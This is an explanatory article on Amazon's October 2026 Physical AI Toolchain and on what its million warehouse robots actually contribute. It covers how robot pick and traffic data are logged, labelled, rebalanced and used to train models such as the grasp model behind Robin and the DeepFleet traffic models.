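# Training new robots on the experience of Amazon's million robots

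## What Amazon announced in October 2026 and which robots it runs

Amazon, the American online retailer, runs more than a million robots in its warehouses. Most carry shelves, carts or containers across the floor. A few thousand are robotic arms, which pick up single items or packages. The company also owns Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud business that rents computers and software to other firms. In October 2026 AWS released a set of tools for building robots and said it had drawn on Amazon's experience with its own machines. Some headlines described this as a plan to train new robots on the experience of the old ones, which is a stronger and largely different claim.

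### What AWS released

AWS presented the Physical AI Toolchain on 7 October 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *AWS lance une boîte à outils open source dédiée à la robotique*. "Physical AI" is the industry's term for AI that acts in the world through a machine. AWS applies it to systems that sense their surroundings, reason about objects and space, move things with motors and adapt to conditions that differ from their training. The toolchain gives developers of these systems, including humanoid robots, autonomous vehicles and factory automation, reference architectures (plans for connecting computing services), reusable code and tools that automate installation. The code is open source, so anyone may read and alter it, but running it as AWS intends means renting AWS's computers. AWS therefore has a commercial interest in promoting the toolchain, which may affect how its managers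 describe how much Amazon's robots contributed to it.

The package covers the work from making synthetic data (training examples from a simulator or a generative model) to improving a robot with the data it sends back from the field. Software from the chipmaker Nvidia runs alongside AWS's own services. Companies can use the whole chain or only the parts they lack, 최 reported in *AWS, 제조·물류용 '피지컬 AI 툴체인' 공개⋯엔비디아 스택 결합* (2026). Uwem Ukpong, an AWS vice president, said in the same article that AWS wanted customers to put more effort into innovation and less into infrastructure. In Le Fil Robotique's *AWS lance une boîte à outils open source d'IA physique* (2026), a machine-written summary of a launch story in the American trade press, Sri Elaprolu, who directs AWS's Frontier AI Science and Engineering group, spoke of an "easy button". According to the same summary, AWS gave no performance figures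 at the launch and named no customer using the complete chain in production.

AWS said briefly that Amazon's operations have more than a million robots and that AWS drew lessons from them for the toolchain. Łysoń (2026), in *Amazon ma już milion robotów*, specifies that these lessons concern deploying, updating, coordinating and maintaining robots in very large numbers. His headline is stronger, and its second half translates as "Now it wants to use their experience to teach the next ones." But he writes in the article that Amazon does not claim to have put all the data from a million robots into one huge model to make a "collective brain" for future machines. This is his own reading, not a statement by Amazon, although it fits what AWS's managers have said since. Boero (2026), in *Amazon partage avec les entreprises les outils inspirés de son million*, writes more cautiously that companies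 receive tools inspired by the million robots.

### Programmed robots and learned robots

"Experience" is an awkward word for a machine. Robots record what they do, and those records change a robot's later behaviour only if engineers have designed its control program to allow it.

For decades programmers wrote such control programs by hand. Elaprolu gave an example in a press briefing at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, in December 2026 (凤凰网, *云计算大厂物理AI布局公开！*, 2026). Suppose a robot has to cross a room. Under the older method, a developer writes rules in advance for each situation, so the robot can handle roughly as many situations as the developer thought of. If a table is in the way and no rule covers tables, the robot gets stuck. A learned model processes the sensor readings as the robot moves, identifies the table and plans a way around it. AWS's *Embodied AI Blog Series, Part 1* describes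 the change as one from "classical, model-based control to data-driven paradigms". Engineers using the classical approach wrote equations for the machine and its surroundings and calculated the motion from them, whereas in the data-driven approach they fit the program to examples.

The program this fitting produces is called a policy. It takes in the robot's sensor readings at a given moment and outputs what the robot should do next. In symbols, *a* = π(*o*), where *o* is the observation (a camera image, the angles of the joints, a force reading), *a* is the action (a motor command, say, or the choice of a spot to grasp) and π is the policy. The policy contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. SiliconANGLE reported that RLDX-1, a recent model for robot hands from the AWS customer RLWRLD, has 8.1 billion of them.

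Engineers find these parameters by training the policy. In the simplest case, they start from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person performing the task or steering the robot through it. Each moment of a recording pairs what the sensors registered with what the person did. A computer runs the policy on the recorded observations, measures how far its actions are from the person's, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the gap. A common measure of the gap is the sum of the squared differences, Σ(π(*oᵢ*) − *aᵢ*)², over all the recorded pairs. After many rounds, the policy's actions come close to the recorded ones. If the recordings were varied enough, the policy also acts sensibly in situations that nobody recorded, which is the method's main appeal. But it can fail badly in situations that have little in common with the examples.

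Engineers can also train a model on outcomes, such as which grasps held and which slipped. The model can then estimate how likely each possible grasp is to hold, and the robot tries the one most likely to hold.

In all these cases, "training on data" means only using the data to change a model's parameters. A technician who reads a fault log and moves a badly placed sensor has used the robot's records but has not trained anything. The log is operating data, while what the technician learns about sensor placement is operating experience. Amazon can pass that experience to a customer in a manual, code or a conversation without sharing any records.

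Models may also need more work after training. Elaprolu pointed out that even with a leading general model, the developers of a hotel robot may have to tune it to the hotel's interior and conditions and to the tasks they have in mind. A company that runs many robots on one large model may also find the computing too expensive and look for a smaller model.

### Three claims under one headline

The headline combines three separate claims: that operating experience shaped AWS's tools, that operating data trains Amazon's own robots, and that outside customers get Amazon's data. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

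AWS itself claims to have this operating experience, and the claim is plausible. Elaprolu told reporters in December that Amazon designs, manufactures and operates its robots, that it has gone through several generations of hardware and software, and that AWS's computing, storage and model-building services have been tested in that business. He said AWS learned from this which kinds of processor suit which tasks, and which methods of distillation work best. Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one, so that the small model fits on the robot's own computer. AWS now offers this knowledge to customers together with its services. Amazon also says, in an overview of its robots, that AWS stores and processes the data from their sensors and cameras. The people who run these services have therefore handled the load from a very large fleet of robots, which few other cloud providers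 have done.

Amazon also passes on some of its experience in person, through an AWS group that places engineers with customers. Alla Simoneau, who heads physical AI in that group, said her team works beside a customer's own engineers for about 45 days (Stevens, 2026, *Forward-deployed engineering scales physical AI*). AWS is investing $1 billion in such placements across all kinds of AI. (Stevens's outlet belongs to a company that was a paid media partner of the conference.) AWS also runs an eight-week programme for robotics start-ups with Nvidia and the non-profit MassRobotics. Seventeen companies have completed it, and a third round begins in January 2027.

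Still, this is a seller's account of its own product. Elaprolu's examples are general, and none links a specific part of the toolchain to a specific warehouse problem. The lessons may also be less useful outside Amazon's controlled warehouses than the number of robots suggests. Elaprolu himself mentioned Telexistence, a Japanese company that by his count has more than 300 humanoid robots in convenience stores, where a breakdown matters more and the robot has to react faster. Keeping a hundred thousand machines running on a marked floor does not necessarily teach someone how to keep a robot running among shoppers.

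There is much better documentation that Amazon trains its own robots on operating data. Amazon's engineers used production records to train the model that chooses grasps for Robin, an arm that handles packages, and records of inventory movements to train DeepFleet, a model that directs the traffic of mobile robots. In both cases, data from one kind of work improved the same kind of work, which does not amount to pooling the records of a million different machines. Ozgur Tohumcu, who runs AWS's automotive and manufacturing business, came closer to the headline in October. He argued that sharing experience among robots and copying the resulting abilities across a worldwide network are worth more than any single machine's learning. His remark, in 凤凰网's *物理AI如何跨过规模化的坎？* (2026), describes fleet learning, in which engineers train a model on operating data from many robots and send the improved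 model back to them. His opinion about the value of fleet learning does not establish that Amazon does this across its whole fleet.

There is no good evidence that customers get Amazon's data, and several facts suggest they don't. Architecture plans, code and installation tools are not datasets. When AWS shows developers how to adapt the robot model π0 on its servers, the training data come from DROID and LIBERO-10, two standard benchmarks in robotics research, and not from an Amazon warehouse. At re:Invent, Elaprolu called the shortage of real-world data one of the field's central problems and advised companies to supplement their real data with simulation and synthetic examples. He cited Config, a Korean firm that combines real data collection with simulation. He would be unlikely to give this advice if AWS were sharing the records of a million robots with customers. RLWRLD, the maker of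 RLDX-1, trains on hundreds of terabytes of data from factories and service businesses.

As part of its toolchain, AWS promotes a loop in which working robots send data to the cloud and a better model comes back. Simoneau says small models on the device make the immediate decisions, while unusual cases go to the cloud for retraining. AWS describes this as a service for the customer, whose own robots supply the data and receive the new model, though a quick reader could think that everyone's robots feed one common model.

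An April 2026 agreement with NEURA Robotics comes closest to opening Amazon's warehouses to an outside robot maker. NEURA uses AWS to train and test its robots, and Amazon "will explore opportunities" to deploy them in selected fulfilment centres, the warehouses where it puts orders together (RoboticsTomorrow, *NEURA Robotics and Amazon Web Services Enter Strategic Collaboration*, 2026). If deployed, the robots would work under Amazon's conditions and might collect their own data, but an agreement to explore deployment does not amount to a transfer of Amazon's records.

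### What the million consists of

How much other machines could learn from the million robots depends heavily on what work those robots do. Amazon entered warehouse robotics in 2012, when it bought Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts start-up, for $775 million, according to The Robot Report's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot* (2025). Kiva's robot drove under a shelf unit, lifted it and carried it to a worker, who no longer had to walk the aisles. 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) explains that workers still picked up the items themselves, so the robot avoided the difficult problem of grasping things like a book or a bottle of shampoo.

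Two years after the purchase, Amazon began developing a new generation, which became Hercules. It carries about 567 kilograms and stands about 20 centimetres high, compared with about 30 for its predecessor, which leaves more room for stock. It also has half as many parts, so it is easier to build and repair. In 2017 Amazon introduced it at six European sites within three months. Improvements like these are examples of operating experience that is valuable to anyone who builds robots but does not involve training a policy.

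The fleet grew quickly after that. Amazon earlier reported 750,000 mobile robots, while Automated Warehouse's *Amazon exec to discuss automation evolution at Robotics Summit & Expo* gave the same figure for all the machines that sort, lift and carry packages. The millionth robot went to a fulfilment centre in Japan in June 2025, joining a network of more than 300 sites. In October 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots, Which Is Bad News* (Wilkins, 2026) presented the figure as though Amazon had just passed it. Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026) gives the correct date and notes that most of the machines are small platforms that move shelves.

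Scott Dresser, the vice president in charge of Amazon Robotics, gave the most useful breakdown in an interview that the technology site Ars Technica published on 12 October 2026. Dresser has known the fleet from its beginning: he came to Amazon with Kiva and first led its software development, according to a speaker's biography at MIT Technology Review. By the account in 虎嗅网, he said that most of the million robots move and transport things, and that the arms which grasp items or packages number only in the thousands. Even ten thousand arms would be one robot in a hundred. Amazon expects to more than double its arms during 2026, a forecast from its second-quarter earnings call and not from the interview. From a base of five thousand, say, doubling would still leave arms at about one per cent of the fleet. (This also means that the two readings of the 750,000 hardly differ.)

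The proportion matters because mobile robots and robotic arms produce very different data. A mobile robot carrying a shelf records positions, speeds, loads and delays, but nothing about how firmly to hold a bottle or how to free a shirt from between two boxes. For a developer whose robot has to handle objects, the relevant part of Amazon's fleet is a few thousand arms.

There is a further difference in how much the machines need to learn at all. btw.media makes the point that the million combines machines with different jobs and different degrees of autonomy. Hercules follows a structured grid on the warehouse floor, a setting in which hand-written rules work well. Vulcan, by contrast, reaches into crowded fabric compartments, and Amazon describes sensors in its tool that measure how hard it pushes or grips, so that it can stop before it damages anything. Dresser said in the October interview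 that Amazon now uses foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks, on the Sparrow arm to deal with the variety of products. The main machines are these:

| Machine | Type | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hercules | Mobile robot | Lifts a shelf unit and brings it to a worker | btw.media |
| Titan | Mobile robot | Carries heavier loads, up to about 1,134 kilograms | The Robot Report |
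| Pegasus | Mobile robot | Moves individual packages with a built-in conveyor | The Robot Report |
| Proteus | Mobile robot | Moves wheeled carts through areas that people also use | btw.media |
| Robin | Robotic arm | Takes packages from a pile and puts them on mobile robots | btw.media |
| Cardinal | Robotic arm | Lifts packages and places them in carts | Automated Warehouse |
| Sparrow | Robotic arm | Handles single items before workers pack them | Automated Warehouse |
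| Vulcan | Robotic arm | Puts items into crowded shelf compartments and takes them out | Amazon |
| Sequoia | Inventory system | Combines mobile robots, a gantry and Sparrow arms to store containers of goods | 虎嗅网 |

Amazon's range of robots keeps changing, especially the newer machines. In June 2026, at an event in Dartford, near London, Amazon showed a warehouse robot that responds to conversational instructions (Tucson Post, *Amazon reveals warehouse robot that responds to commands*). Dresser expects wider use of Vulcan in 2027. Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several arms at once, in October 2025 (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*). By 25 February 2026, Amazon had added a note at the top of that page saying that it no longer used Blue Jay, although the underlying technology would carry on in other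 parts of its network.

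## Choosing which robot data to record and keep

An arm in an Amazon warehouse can produce several photographs and a video for every item it lifts. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) reported in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* that the Robin arms alone handled up to 5 million packages a day. Nobody could look at all the resulting images and video, so engineers have to choose what a robot logs, what it sends to the cloud, which cases they keep for training and which of those a person must label. The trained model may fail on whatever these choices leave out.

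### What the machines can record

A mobile robot's record is compact. *DeepFleet* (2025), the paper on Amazon's traffic model, represents the warehouse floor as a network of marked locations. It describes each robot at each moment by its position, heading and goal, and by whether it is carrying a load. The robot's possible actions are driving forward, turning, loading, unloading and waiting. Engineers can read routes directly from such records, but they have to calculate delays as (*t* − *t₀*)/*t*, where *t* is the time a set of trips took and *t₀* is the time they would have taken if robots could pass through one another. If the trips took 100 minutes and would have taken 80 without interference, the delay is 0.2. Only *t* comes from the log, so engineers have to estimate *t₀*.

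Faults need their own entry, because lack of movement alone doesn't distinguish a robot waiting for traffic from one with a dead motor. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), an experiment with 96 robots, marked system errors separately from failed attempts and recorded the robot and time of each error. Without this separation, a software crash could be mistaken for evidence that the robot chose a bad movement.

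Arms produce much bulkier records. Each Robin record in the 2023 study held a colour image from above, a depth image, the outcome, and details of the station, the arm and its tool. The pick consisted of a point in space, the angle of the tool and the set of suction cups to switch on. *ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of more than 235,000 picks from an arm in an Amazon warehouse. The dataset also includes photographs taken during the transfer and after placement, video at 30 frames a second, and a list of the container's contents with their dimensions and weights.

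Besides the forces on its tool, Vulcan monitors the suction pressure while it pulls an item out, and it takes ten low-resolution images a second, according to Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions*. The arm uses these readings as it works, but Amazon may not keep them. Amazon has published a fair amount about the datasets behind particular models but little about its routine logs, such as how long it stores them or how much video it discards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much usable data from the million robots still exists.

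### Labelling the outcome without a person

A record of a pick is far more useful if it includes the outcome, and with millions of picks, equipment has to supply most of those labels. In the ARMBench station, several barcode scanners identified the item, and a worker scanned it by hand if they all missed the code. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, tested arms set up like Robin, with a perception system that logged a missed pick if a package had not reached its mobile robot. On an arm that lifts by suction, a sudden change of pressure usually means that the seal has broken, so the reading that makes the arm try another spot could also label the first attempt as a failure. A scale under the tray can reveal a different mistake, since a reading of 600 grams for an item the warehouse lists at 300 probably means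 the arm has lifted two.

People still need to label some outcomes, because a correct barcode doesn't show whether the box is torn. For ARMBench, a technician labeled each pick as normal, a multiple pick (several items lifted at once), or damaged packaging, and expert annotators checked the labels. Mitash and colleagues also trained a model to spot these defects in photographs. It found 73% of the packaging defects but only 34% of the multiple picks, with false alarms on 5% of normal cases. They say warehouses typically need a model to detect more than 95% of defects, with false alarms below 1%. These were first baselines from 2023, and a current model would presumably do better.

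Automatic labels also don't show why a pick failed. Li and colleagues found in 2023 that a sizeable share of Robin's failed picks came from factors missing from the model's inputs, such as worn suction cups. If the log omits the condition of the cups, the model will learn to associate the failure with the package instead.

### Deciding what to send and what to keep

AWS promotes a loop in which the robot makes immediate decisions on board. Sri Elaprolu said that video and telemetry (a machine's routine readings) suit cloud storage, in the December briefing covered by 智东西's *云计算大厂物理AI布局公开！自研AI芯片被世界模型用上，超百万台机器人部署经验开放* (2026).

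Sending all the data is expensive because the operator pays for the network, storage and annotators' time. The patent *On-robot data collection* (April 2026) lists three triggers for sending data to a person: the robot has just failed a task, the model's confidence is low, or two sensors disagree, such as when a camera shows a package on the tool but the pressure sensor registers no seal. A patent doesn't prove that anyone uses the method, but Amazon has used the confidence trigger on Robin. Low-confidence images went automatically to human annotators and then into the training set, according to Amazon Science's *Robin deals with a world where things are changing all around it*. Wessling described the same practice in *How Amazon trained its robot Robin to sort packages* (April 2022), so it is at least four years old.

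Annotation is slow, and a useless image takes as much work to label as a valuable one. Images in the main part of ARMBench contain an average of 10.5 objects. Technicians outlined every object, and two more people checked the result.

The valuable records are usually failures. Suppose a model gives a pick a 99% chance of success, and count success as 1 and failure as 0. If the pick succeeds, the squared gap between prediction and outcome is 0.01², or 0.0001. If it fails, the squared gap is 0.99², or about 0.98. That is nearly ten thousand times as large, so training changes the parameters much more. Another thousand easy successes would hardly change the model. The Robin arm made so few mistakes in testing that its engineers at first "had to imagine how the robot would make a mistake", said Bhavana Chandrashekhar, a software development manager at Amazon. A large gap can also come from a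 torn suction cup or a wrong label, so engineers should check the most surprising records before training on them.

The model needs successes as well as failures, because it has to learn what distinguishes them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* used each failure as a search query to find similar but successful stretches in the fleet's records. For instance, when a robot failed to insert the second flower in an arrangement, the search returned similar clips that were successful.

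Keeping every failed pick but only a sample of the successes can make a log much smaller, though a model trained on the result will underestimate the chance of success. Suppose a log covers 100,000 picks with a success rate of 93.73%, the best result in Amazon's large comparison of methods on Robin. It contains 93,730 successes and 6,270 failures. If engineers keep every failure and draw 6,270 successes at random, they have 12,540 records, about an eighth of the log. Half of those records are failures, so the model would estimate about a 50% chance of success for a typical pick instead of about 94%.

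To correct this, engineers need the share of successes they kept, *r* = 6,270/93,730 ≈ 0.067. If the model's estimate is *q*, the corrected probability is

*p* = *q* / (*q* + *r*(1 − *q*)).

The correction raises an estimate of 0.2 to 0.789, one of 0.5 to 0.937 and one of 0.8 to 0.984. The order of the picks stays the same, so an arm that always takes the best available pick would choose the same one without the correction. But if the arm follows a rule such as leaving a package to a worker when the chance of success is below 90%, uncorrected estimates would send far too many packages to workers.

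The formula also assumes that the engineers discarded successes at random. If they kept more of the uncertain ones, as they would under the low-confidence rule, each record needs its own weight, equal to one divided by the probability that they kept it.

Amazon's teams have dealt with the imbalance in several ways. For the 2023 Robin model, they raised failures to about 15% of the training data. Mitash and colleagues cut the normal examples down to the number of defects, as in the example above. Wang, van Baar and colleagues had eleven successes for every failure in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025). They kept every example and weighted the two groups differently in training, which can distort the probabilities in much the same way.

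### Cases missing from the log

Some cases are never recorded, and balancing successes against failures does not supply them. An arm can try only one pick, or at most a few, before the pile changes, so nobody learns how the alternatives would have turned out. Amazon had long programmed Robin to grasp packages near the centre, so Robin's records contained few grasps near the edge, which the arm needs when another package is in the way.

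The remedy is deliberate exploration, in which the robot sometimes makes choices it normally wouldn't. Li and colleagues replaced about 41,000 of their 395,000 training records with picks at random places on the package. They scored each model by how often it ranked a randomly chosen successful pick above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score rose from 0.802 to 0.848 on picks scattered across packages but barely changed on central picks, from 0.755 to 0.758. The number of records stayed the same, so the improvement came from their variety. Wang and colleagues added 8,461 random picks, about 3% as many as in their main training set, and raised the score on a test with many partly hidden items from 85.9 to 88.1 out of 100.

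However, exploration causes more picks to fail. When Robin arms considered picks anywhere on a package instead of near the centre, their success rate fell from 93.73% to 93.10%, or 630 more failures in every 100,000 picks. Some failed picks leave a package on the floor or blocking the station, and a worker has to deal with it. An operator could limit the harm by exploring only with sturdy goods or at quiet times.

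Old records may also not match the conditions in which a new robot will work. The machines that have run longest supply most of the data, but packaging changes with the seasons, and Amazon's arms and tools vary between sites. Li and colleagues concluded that newer data improved their model, and its score on central picks rose from 0.725 to 0.755. But the older dataset was also smaller, at about 230,000 records, and the model trained on it did slightly better on scattered picks (0.807 against 0.802). The evidence that a change of place matters is clearer. A model trained to outline objects on ARMBench's main image set scored 0.72 on similar images and 0.25 on images from another warehouse. Engineers can reduce such problems by drawing records evenly from different sites, tools and periods, if the log includes those details. They can also test the model on data it wasn't trained on, as Amazon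 did with *DeepFleet* by setting aside seven days of data from seven warehouse floors.

The hardest cases may be missing from the data because of human fallback, in which a worker takes over a task the robot cannot plan or complete. Vulcan's software checks images of a compartment beforehand and leaves an item to a worker if too many others obstruct it, so the arm has no attempt to learn from. Such cases can outnumber the recorded failures. In the 2025 tests, arms like Robin found no feasible pick about 4.5% of the time but missed the package only 2.2% of the time. Li and colleagues then introduced a method that cut missed picks to 1.8% but left the 4.5% practically unchanged, as they had expected, because the underlying model had learned only to predict missed picks.

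At a minimum, operators can log each handover to a person with an image and the reason for it, though a recording of how the person solved the problem would be more useful. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots, covers several methods in which a supervisor takes over from the policy and the system records the corrections. One of them, ThriftyDAgger, requests help when a situation is unfamiliar or failure seems likely. In *Mulligan* (2026), researchers directed data collection towards difficult situations while an operator stood ready to intervene. Robot and operator together completed 98% of 1,009 attempts at three physical tasks, and the operator's share of the work generally fell over time. This suggests that robots can collect hard cases and still get the work done. But an operator watched every attempt, which would be hard to arrange for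 thousands of warehouse arms.

### Recordings of people

Demonstrations need to be selected differently from robot logs. A failed pick in the logs is useful if it is labeled as a failure, but a failed demonstration usually does harm because the policy learns to copy whatever the person did.

A 2026 trial by AWS and Telexistence, the Japanese company with robots in convenience stores, shows how much sorting robot data can take. Telexistence's operators steer its robots remotely through real tasks, and the company trains models on the recordings. AWS's *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store* describes how the two companies adapted Nvidia's DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that predicts both what the robot's cameras will show next and how the robot should move. AWS contributed computers and engineers, while the real recordings came from Telexistence's robots, not from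 Amazon's warehouses.

One set contained 183 demonstrations of picking up coloured blocks, and human reviewers judged 91 of them too noisy because the robot sat idle, the operator picked the wrong colour or a hand strayed into the picture. AWS also built an automatic filter, which flagged 72 recordings for more than a minute of inactivity, anything unexpected in the scene or an unfinished task. The totals do not show whether the filter and the reviewers rejected the same recordings, though AWS calls them roughly consistent. The filter missed at least 19 of the 91 recordings that the reviewers rejected, about a fifth.

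The trial did not produce a working shop robot. After training on clean simulated data, the best version of the model completed the block task in 45% of simulated attempts. After training on the real recordings, the model never succeeded in the simulator. The engineers blamed mismatches between the real robot and its simulated copy, along with noise left in the recordings, so the failure may be due to the test as much as the data. They had 692 recordings of the robot picking up bottles at the checkout but no simulator for that task, so they could only compare the model's movements with the operators'. Doubling the training steps cut the average error by 55.6%, but in the block task a lower error had not reliably meant a higher success rate.

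*Amazon just put AI into human-trained store robots. Is this the future?* (Owens, 2026) looks at the trial from the staff's side. One person has to perform a task cleanly for the camera and another has to check the footage, and shops have no established role or pay rate for either. Owens's magazine, which is for personnel managers, advises employers to treat filming staff for robot training as workplace monitoring, and to agree in writing who owns the footage and whether staff are paid for it. AWS mentions the hand in the picture only as a flaw in the data, and does not say whether Telexistence's operators consented to this use of their recordings or what they earned.

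These recordings also measure the person at the controls, which is a good reason to treat them as monitoring. AWS's filter counts idle time. In the 96-robot experiment, the researchers charted each operator's success rate over 20 trials per task, and the operators' breaks appear as gaps in the robots' timelines. Engineers need such figures to judge the quality of the data, but a manager could also use them to evaluate the operator.

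## Training a traffic model for mobile robots

Mobile robots make up most of Amazon's fleet, and their logs can be used to train a traffic model without human labels. A log that records every robot's position at one moment also records what each robot did next, so the correct answer to any prediction is already on record. The clearest case of Amazon training a model on data from these robots is DeepFleet, a set of foundation models that predict how robots will move across a warehouse floor. Amazon trained DeepFleet on logs from hundreds of thousands of robots. The company announced it in June 2025, together with its millionth robot, and its researchers published the details that August.

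### Why robots hold one another up

In this example, an aisle is ten cells long and one robot wide, and a robot needs one second per cell. Robot A drives to the sixth cell and spends eight seconds there lifting a shelf unit. Robot B entered two seconds after A, so it gets as far as the fifth cell and waits six seconds. Robot C, two seconds behind B, waits five. Together, B's and C's trips take 31 seconds instead of 20, so their delay is 11/31 of their total trip time, or about 0.35. B would have arrived two seconds sooner by taking a neighbouring aisle, which would have added four seconds to its trip. But B's route planner had to choose an aisle when B entered, while A was still moving.

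Michael Wolf, a scientist at Amazon Robotics, explains in Amazon Science's *Watch Amazon's mobile robots in action* that adding robots to a floor raises its output only until they start to get in one another's way. The causes differ between buildings. On floors where robots carry shelf units, the stored shelves leave little room to drive. On sorting floors, where robots carry packages to chutes, a rush of packages to the same few chutes can cause a jam. *Congestion Prediction for Large Fleets of Mobile Robots*, a 2023 Amazon study by Yu and Wolf, reports that about 40% of packages typically went to the busiest 10% of chutes.

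Amazon trains a model to forecast its robots' traffic because simulating the next minute with the software it wrote to drive them is impractical. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time takes too much computing, and the planning software already uses all the time available. Small uncertainties also add up at every crossing, and Yu and Wolf considered it futile to simulate robots' positions more than several seconds ahead. A trained model can give a rough answer quickly. Amazon also thinks the model may learn more general skills from forecasting, much as language models did from predicting the next word.

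### What the models learn from

The training records in *DeepFleet* contain the robots' states (such as their positions and goals) and actions. They also describe each location on the floor, including whether robots use it for travel, charging, storage, or collecting and dropping off goods. The model predicts the next states and actions from those of the last few steps.

In the most accurate design, the penalty for a prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the action the robot took. If the robot drove forward, a predicted probability of 0.9 for that action gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3.

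Training on this penalty teaches the model to imitate Amazon's existing traffic software, which produced the actions in the log. The model learns the software's mistakes too, and the training gives it no information about what would have worked better.

The program predicts a whole minute step by step, starting each prediction from the result of the last. If two robots are about to enter the same cell, one enters and the other waits.

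The researchers compared four ways of representing the robots and the floor:

- The robot-centric model considers one robot at a time, with the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor locations and the 100 nearest objects, and predicts that robot's next action.
- The robot-floor model also predicts each robot's next action, but gives every robot information about the whole floor.
- The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which each cell is a pixel, and predicts the next picture.
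- The graph-floor model treats the floor as a network of locations joined by the permitted moves, and passes information from each location to its neighbours.

### How well they predict

*DeepFleet* compares each model's prediction of 60 seconds of traffic with what the robots did. For position, it uses dynamic time warping, which matches two routes after stretching or compressing them in time. A prediction that has a robot following the right route slightly late gets a small error. The paper scores a robot's state (such as whether it carries a load) and the timing of loading and unloading in the same way. Congestion delay error is the relative error in the predicted share of time that robots lose because of other robots. The table gives the results; lower errors are better.

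| Design | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error (metres) | State error | Timing error | Congestion delay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.68 | 0.11 | 14.91 | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.11 | 0.23 | 6.53 | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.02 | 1.58 | 48.29 | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.75 | 0.75 | 21.35 | 14.2% |

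The robot-centric model did best on everything except timing. If robots actually lost 20% of their time to congestion, the robot-centric model's 3.4% error would mean a forecast of about 19.3% or 20.7%. With the image-floor model's error, the forecast could be 57%. In the image-floor model's forecasts, robots also made large jumps from one second to the next.

The position forecasts are much less accurate. Even the best model's predicted routes were nearly nine metres from the real ones on average, probably too far to tell whether a particular robot will block a particular aisle. The predicted total delay can still be about right, because errors in different places cancel out. But planning routes requires knowing where and when the delay will occur, which the congestion score doesn't measure.

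The designs are also harder to compare than the table suggests, because the researchers sized each model to fit the hardware they had, and the amounts of data differ sevenfold. The firmest result is that the image-floor model failed. It did worse than the robot-floor model on every measure, despite being slightly larger and having four times as much data. The researchers also conclude that giving every robot the whole floor uses parameters inefficiently. The evidence for this is weaker, because the robot-floor model had the least data and still beat the graph-floor model on everything except position, although the graph-floor model came fairly close with about a sixty-fifth of the parameters.

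### More data and larger models

Amazon says it has "literally billions of hours" of navigation data. The largest training set in the paper held about 5 million robot-hours, which is half a per cent of one billion. A million robots working nonstop would produce that much in five hours. Most of the fleet's traffic records were therefore not used to train these models, so it matters whether adding them would help.

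In both the robot-centric and graph-floor designs, larger models reached a lower error than smaller ones trained on the same amount of data. A larger model also needs more computation for each example, so engineers with a fixed computing budget need a model large enough to learn the patterns but small enough to train on enough examples.

For the graph-floor design, the best model size and the best amount of training data both rose steadily as the computing budget increased a hundredfold. Extending the trend, the researchers estimated that the best use of 10²² arithmetic operations would be to train a model of about 1.06 billion parameters on 6.6 million recorded stretches of floor traffic. That model would be about eighty times the size of the one in the table, but they expected training to take only a few weeks on a small cluster of processors. They couldn't make the same estimate for the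 robot-centric design because its training runs were too short.

These curves track training error, so they are evidence that larger models imitate traffic better, but that doesn't necessarily make a warehouse faster. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the work. *Autonomous mobile robot operations in production logistics* (Klein and Jeong, 2026) offers a public dataset of mobile-robot work, but it covers only nine eight-hour shifts in a laboratory.

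### Turning a forecast into better routes

To direct robots with a forecast, engineers have to convert it into scores that a route planner can compare. *DeepFleet* does not include this step, but Yu and Wolf did this in their earlier study with a smaller model.

Their model divides the next minute into six windows of ten seconds and predicts the delay at every cell in each window. Its inputs are where robots have recently been held up and where each robot's planned route will probably take it. The planner searches for the fastest route. Normally it counts only the travel time on an empty floor, but Yu and Wolf added the predicted delay for each cell at the time the robot would get there. In the aisle example, a forecast delay of six seconds raises the estimated time through the aisle from 10 seconds to 16. The detour takes 14, so the planner sends B around.

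The same forecast gives a better estimate of arrival times:

*T* = *T₀* + *α* · Σ*D*

Here *T₀* is the time the trip would take on an empty floor and Σ*D* is the sum of the predicted delays along the route. Each predicted delay combines the delays of all robots at a cell, so Yu and Wolf multiplied the sum by *α* = 0.66 to approximate one robot's share. A trip that takes 40 seconds on an empty floor, with 12 seconds of predicted delay, would take about 48 seconds. In their test, the typical error was 7.6 seconds, down from 14.7 when delays were ignored. More accurate arrival estimates should help the system decide which robot takes which job, but Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* left testing this for future research.

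Yu and Wolf tested the routes in a simulator, using package demand from Amazon's records on two sorting floors with 810 and 850 robots. The robots completed an average of 4.4% more deliveries per hour than with a planner that assumed the delays of the past ten seconds would continue. The gains ranged from 1.0% to 7.7% depending on the day. Their model used the image-like representation that later failed in DeepFleet. The representation may have worked here because the model predicted delays at places and didn't have to follow individual robots, each only one pixel in size.

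Routing robots by a traffic forecast can make the forecast wrong. If the system uses the forecast to send ten robots around the same blocked aisle, they may jam the detour. The system can reduce this problem by updating the forecast whenever it changes a route, but engineers still have to test it with the forecasts influencing traffic, because tests on old logs can't show how that influence changes the traffic.

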